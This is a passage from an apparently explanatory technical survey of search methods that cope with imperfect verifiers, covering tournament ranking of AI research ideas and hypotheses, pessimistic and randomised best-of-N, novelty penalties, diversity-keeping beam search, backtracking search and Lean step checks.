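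The model's ideas came from a wide search. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the program generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ratings predicted good research by having 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas of both kinds. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The table, based on the figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, shows how average ratings changed between the idea and the finished project.

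| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas initially scored higher than the experts' on effectiveness (6.00 versus 4.83) but ended up scoring lower (4.13 versus 4.78). The final difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the experts' ideas were better. It provides much stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas.

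Selection could explain the drop in ratings if the model that ranked the ideas and the human reviewers overrated the same features, such as a confident description of an untested method. The model's ideas had beaten thousands of others in a tournament, and some may have won because the ranking model overrated them. But the reviewers' first ratings played no part in the tournament, so random errors by the ranking model wouldn't have inflated them.

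Another explanation is that language models write ideas that sound better than they are, with or without a tournament. Carrying out some randomly chosen ideas alongside the top-ranked ones would help separate the two explanations. So would varying the number of initial ideas, to see whether the winners of larger tournaments lose more of their rating.

Using a model as the reviewer can introduce a different bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models' reviews of papers focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. A search that relied on such reviews might be biased toward sound but unoriginal projects.

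### Tournaments between hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses a tournament to improve hypotheses as well as rank them. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), hypotheses go through rounds of critique, debate and revision, and receive Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

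1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore corresponds to a 76% chance of winning.

The ratings rose as the system used more compute. The team also entered solutions suggested by human experts. Revised versions of these solutions improved at about the same rate as the system's own hypotheses at first, but later overtook them.

Higher ratings are weak evidence of better science, because they measure how often the system's own judge prefers one hypothesis to another. The ratings would also rise if revision made the hypotheses more persuasive but no more likely to be true. As with repeated grading of proofs, more comparisons wouldn't correct any consistent preference the judge has for a certain style.

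The team acknowledges that the ratings are not based on ground truth. They compared the ratings with accuracy on GPQA questions and found that higher-rated answers were generally more accurate. This is evidence that the judge works on questions with known answers, where its knowledge may be enough to recognise a mistake. It is weaker evidence that the judge can rate new hypotheses. Average accuracy at each rating level can also hide errors in the few top-rated answers.

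A laboratory test can confirm a winning hypothesis, but testing the ranking also requires testing hypotheses that lost. If three of the top five succeed in the laboratory, but three of five chosen at random would have succeeded too, the tournament did no better than random selection. To test whether wider search helps, researchers could compare the success rates of winners from small and large tournaments.

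*CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a biology system that makes experiments part of the search. A model compares every pair of hypotheses using the same evidence, and the results update the hypotheses' Elo ratings. The system chooses which hypotheses to revise by balancing each one's rating against how often it has already been revised, much as MCTS still explores branches it has rarely visited.

When the evidence can't separate two explanations, the program proposes an experiment that could. For the resistant bacteria, it could propose measuring whether the antibiotic around the cells stays intact. An enzyme that destroys the antibiotic would leave less of it, while a pump would only move it. Results that pass review become evidence for later comparisons.

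Experiments provide information that no judge has, but they aren't sound checkers. Suppose one hypothesis in 100 is true, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. Only 14% of the hypotheses with positive results would be true. If a good ranking raised the share of tested hypotheses that are true to one in ten, that figure would rise to 64%.

Repeating the experiment helps too, but it won't correct a fault in the design. If the pump blocker kills bacteria by itself, every repeat will seem to confirm the pump hypothesis until someone tests the blocker without the antibiotic.

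## Search rules that depend less on the top score

Some methods limit the harm from overrated candidates without improving the verifier. They change only how the search uses its scores.

### Choosing from near the top

Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that ranks N solutions by score and picks one at random from the top 1/M. M sets the search pressure, and a larger N only adds solutions to that top group.

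Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a rule based on pessimism, the principle of distrusting high scores where the verifier has seen little evidence. The rule penalises choices that stray too far from what the generator normally writes. Let w be the factor by which the rule raises or lowers an answer's probability. The average of (w − 1)² over the generator's answers is called the χ² divergence. Maximising the average score minus β/2 times this divergence gives

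w = max(0, (s − λ)/β)

Here s is the answer's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rule never picks an answer that scores below the cut-off. Above it, the factor rises linearly with the score. In practice, the method draws many samples and accepts each one with probability proportional to w.

The earlier decoy example shows the benefit. Suppose one sample in a thousand is a decoy that scores 1.0, correct solutions score 0.9 and all other solutions score 0.2. The table shows how often each rule would return a correct solution from a very large pool.

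| Rule | 10% of samples correct | 1% of samples correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 99% | 10% |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.05 | 99% | 15% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.005 | 97% | 89% |

The best setting depends on how often the generator succeeds. A cautious setting works well on the easier problem but wastes most of the search on the harder one, because it keeps picking ordinary wrong solutions.

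Both rules protect against rare errors, whether random or systematic, but not common ones. If 10% of samples were correct and another 5% shared a fallacy that the verifier scored above the correct samples, half of the top 10% would be wrong.

Neither rule needs extra calls to the verifier, but each requires choosing a parameter, M or β. Huang and colleagues tested their pessimistic rule with several generators on GSM8K. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule's did not fall. But Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in those experiments.

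### When plain best-of-N is already optimal

Huang and colleagues compare each rule with an ideal policy, such as one that gives only correct answers, and call the rule's shortfall in average quality "regret". The smallest regret that any rule can guarantee depends on ε², the verifier's mean squared error on the generator's answers, and on C. To compute C, divide the ideal policy's probability of each answer by the generator's, then average this ratio over the ideal policy's answers. If the generator is right 1% of the time and the ideal policy is the generator with its wrong answers removed, C is 100.

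They prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below

¼√(Cε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.025. If β is well chosen, the pessimistic rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, and it doesn't eventually fail as N grows. Best-of-N matches it only under a stricter condition, that the ideal policy doesn't give any single answer a far higher probability than the generator does. An ideal policy that often gives a few excellent answers that the generator very rarely produces would violate this condition.

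The condition is much easier to meet when answers are either right or wrong. The ideal policy can then raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and best-of-N with the right N is also optimal. So on maths problems with an answer key, the pessimistic rule has no theoretical advantage over best-of-N at the best N, but it does protect against choosing too large an N.

The disagreement concerns open-ended tasks such as dialogue and creative writing. Sriraman and Block argue that average quality is the wrong measure there, because people usually judge answers by comparing them in pairs. A very rare but extremely valuable answer can change the average a lot but hardly affects how often one policy's answers beat another's.

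They therefore measure win rate, and define the verifier's error as how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. They also construct cases where the regret of Huang and colleagues' rule is arbitrarily many times larger than the regret of picking from the top 1/M.

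These results are compatible because they use different measures of both success and verifier error. But Sriraman and Block's error measure suits maths poorly. It counts half an error whenever the verifier gives different scores to two equally wrong answers. On a hard problem where nearly every answer is wrong, a PRM that ranked every correct solution first but never gave tied scores would have a measured error of almost one half, which would make their guarantee almost vacuous.

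### Penalising unfamiliar solutions

The rules above treat all high scores alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block instead try to identify which solutions have unreliable scores.

Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the solution into a list of internal numbers. Yu, Wu and Block train a small second network to predict those numbers from ordinary solutions written by the generator. This training requires no correct answers. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of solution and badly on unusual ones, so its prediction error can serve as a warning. The search returns the solution with the highest

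score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team calls this method "caution", because earlier systems used the same kind of prediction error to reward curiosity.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and up to N = 512 solutions per problem. The second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. BIG-Bench Hard, the last test in the table, consists of reasoning tasks from outside maths. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

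| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, but it can't add information that the reward model lacks. On the two unfamiliar tests, the best choice was to ignore the reward model's score and return the most familiar-looking solution.

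The penalty may also work partly by detecting unusual formats. One problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. A wrong solution halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400, so it answered 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first among 1,000 solutions, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that the solution looked unusual because it ignored the required answer format. The same mistake in the usual format might have escaped the penalty.

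Caution is therefore best suited to systematic errors on unusual text, and offers little protection against a common fallacy in a familiar style. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the solution. Predictors that matched the reward model's internal numbers more closely gave lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual solutions too well. The tests used scores for whole solutions, so they don't show whether caution would help a beam search choose steps.

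### Keeping a varied beam

The simplest change to beam search is to choose which candidates to keep partly at random. Yu, Li and Wang did this in the experiment on maths solutions described earlier. Nearly uniform sampling kept a viable candidate more often than selecting the eight highest-scoring candidates did.

Suppose 8 of 64 candidates are viable, but the verifier ranks 8 non-viable ones above them all. Keeping the top eight discards every viable candidate, while keeping eight at random retains at least one 68% of the time. If only one candidate is viable, however, random selection keeps it only one time in eight, and even a mediocre verifier might do better. Random selection needs no extra computation and can help with systematic errors, but it ignores any useful information in the scores.

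Joo and Klabjan's maximin search keeps more of that information. It selects a set of candidates with high scores that are also unlike one another, so that a single misjudgement is less likely to affect them all. It measures the similarity of each pair on a scale from 0 to 1, using the PRM's internal representation of the text. For a beam of fixed size, it then looks for the set with the highest value of

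sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities)

The second sum includes each candidate's similarity to itself, which is 1, and counts every pair twice. B sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the search can keep two of three candidates. Two are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, and they score 0.95 and 0.94. The third takes a different approach, scores 0.85, and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. With B = 0.5, the pair of near-copies gets 1.89 − 0.5√3.9 = 0.90. The first copy and the third candidate get 1.80 − 0.5√2.2 = 1.06, so the search keeps that pair.

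The square root comes from assuming that the PRM makes similar errors on similar candidates, and that B limits how large those errors can be and how abruptly they can change. Under these assumptions, the penalty equals the largest total error the chosen set could have. Sixteen identical candidates get a penalty of 16B because their errors are the same and add up, while sixteen unrelated candidates get only 4B. Maximising the formula therefore gives the set with the highest worst-case total quality, which is why the method is called maximin.

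The team tested maximin search on maths problems with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 64 candidates. Both step-level searches kept 16 of the 64 in each round.

| Generator and test | Best-of-N | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen, MATH | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
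| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Phi, GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi, MATH | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Phi, AIME 2024 | 5.6% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Phi, AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The clearest gain is on MATH with Phi, where maximin search solved 19 more of the 500 problems than ordinary beam search. Joo and Klabjan report average relative improvements of 17% to 35%, but averages calculated from their published accuracies are only about 3% to 28%. Much of the average gain comes from AIME, which has 30 problems a year. For example, with Phi and a budget of 16, accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is just over one extra problem.

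They also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered beam search's accuracy by 12.7% of its original value and maximin search's by only 1.4%. Maximin search can therefore help with random errors as well as errors shared by similar candidates. It would help less if the PRM rewarded the same flaw, such as unnecessary length, in very different solutions, because variety alone wouldn't remove it.

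The method adds only about 0.3% to the running time and requires no training. Its accuracy depends on B. On the same 100 problems, fixed values between 0.03 and 1 gave accuracies from 71% to 78%. The default rule, which re-estimates B from how much the step scores vary within each solution, gave 79%. The largest budget was 64 candidates, too few to show whether the advantage lasts in a very wide search.

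### Going back at random

Beam search can't return to a partial solution that it has discarded. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, propose a search called VGB that keeps one partial solution at a time but can undo steps. It uses a verifier that estimates the chance of success, like an OVM. At each point, the search does the following:

1. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the solution with that step added.
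2. Give the option of undoing the latest step a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current partial solution.
3. Choose one of these moves at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
4. Repeat until a solution is complete.

The version they analyse mathematically also stays where it is half the time and runs for a fixed number of moves.

Suppose the current partial solution scores 0.4. If the scores after the possible next steps also average 0.4, weighted by the generator's probabilities, the search goes back 50% of the time. If they average 0.1, the 0.4 was probably too high, and the search goes back 80% of the time. If they average 0.8, it goes back 33% of the time. The search can therefore use later scores to correct an earlier judgement.

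In VGB, an inflated score makes the search more likely to enter a partial solution but also more likely, by the same factor, to backtrack out of it, so the two effects cancel in the long run. If an exact program scores the finished solutions, VGB returns each correct one with probability proportional to the generator's probability of writing it. Errors in the scores of partial solutions slow the search but don't change which solutions it eventually favours.

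A search that only moves forward lacks this protection. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and any string without a c is correct. Suppose the verifier overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%. A forward search that uses these scores as weights then chooses the letter a 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 240 extra a's, nearly five times the normal random variation. The accumulated error makes the strings less varied, but they are all still correct.

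VGB can also use information that arrives late. In another example, every score describes the partial solution as it was one step earlier. A forward search can't use these scores to choose its next step, but VGB can use them to decide whether to undo the last one.

The guarantee requires every intermediate score to be within a fixed factor of the true chance of success. Within that limit, errors can be random, shared or systematic. A score of zero for a viable step breaks the condition, and the search would never take that step. Backtracking also can't correct the final score if the final check accepts a decoy.

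In the guarantee for backtracking, the number of moves per run grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. A run may also stop partway through a solution and have to start again, which makes the total grow with the cube of the length. If scores can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the bound on moves per run is 16 times larger than with exact scores. Backtracking is still far faster than independent sampling when the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length.

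Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail when every score is exact. Solutions in their example are strings of binary digits that the generator chooses at random. With 20 digits, the rewards are:

- **First digit 0:** the reward is 1 if the last ten digits are all 0, and zero otherwise.
- **First digit 1:** the reward is always 1/512.

During the first ten digits, a string that starts with 0 has an expected reward of 1/1,024, because the generator would rarely write ten zeros. A string that starts with 1 has an expected reward of 1/512. A beam search that keeps up to 512 strings therefore eventually drops every string that starts with 0 and returns a string with a reward of 1/512. Sampling finished strings in proportion to their reward gives an average reward of at least one third.

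The scores are correct averages, but the search is meant to find the best result it can reach. This example depends on partial credit. If every solution is either right or wrong and the exact chance of success is above zero, at least one next step also has a chance above zero. A search that considers every next step and follows the highest exact score will therefore reach a correct solution. For ordinary maths problems, errors in the scores and missing candidates matter more.

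Most tests of VGB used small or artificial tasks. In one, a small language model completed strings of matching brackets with the help of a trained verifier. No tested setting of two simpler methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, the task was to write test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the desired spread of lengths better than a forward search did, but its test cases were no more varied. Its benefits usually required extra computation. Puzzles and Lean proofs seem natural next tests, because both have an exact final check.

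### Checking individual steps in Lean

An exact checker can also replace the PRM's judgement on some steps of an ordinary written solution. A language model translates a step into a small Lean statement that the step follows from the earlier lines. A prover then tries to prove or disprove it.

In the fraction problem from the first section, 5x = 2(3x − 7) implies 5x = 6x − 14, and Lean can confirm this with routine algebra. Lean can also disprove the mistaken step to 5x = 6x − 7 with x = 14, which satisfies the original equation but not the new one. A PRM might overrate that step every time because it looks natural, but a correct formal check would always reject it.

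The translation can still be wrong. The step from 5x = 6x − 14 to x = 14 is correct for ordinary numbers. If the translator uses Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction never goes below zero, x = 0 also satisfies the first equation, so Lean would reject the correct step. A translation that accidentally adds a contradictory assumption would let any step pass.

Even if the model translates each step successfully 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 35% of ten-step solutions can be checked completely. Discarding the rest would lose many correct solutions. The search could instead treat an untranslated step as undecided and use the PRM's score for it. A wide search might also exploit the translator's errors by finding steps that it misstates in a solution's favour.

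Every check needs a translation and at least one proof attempt, which normally takes much more computation than computing a PRM score. FoVer avoids this extra computation during search because it uses exact checks only to label training data.

This kind of check is easiest in algebra and arithmetic. Arguments that rely on a diagram or leave several cases to the reader are harder to translate.
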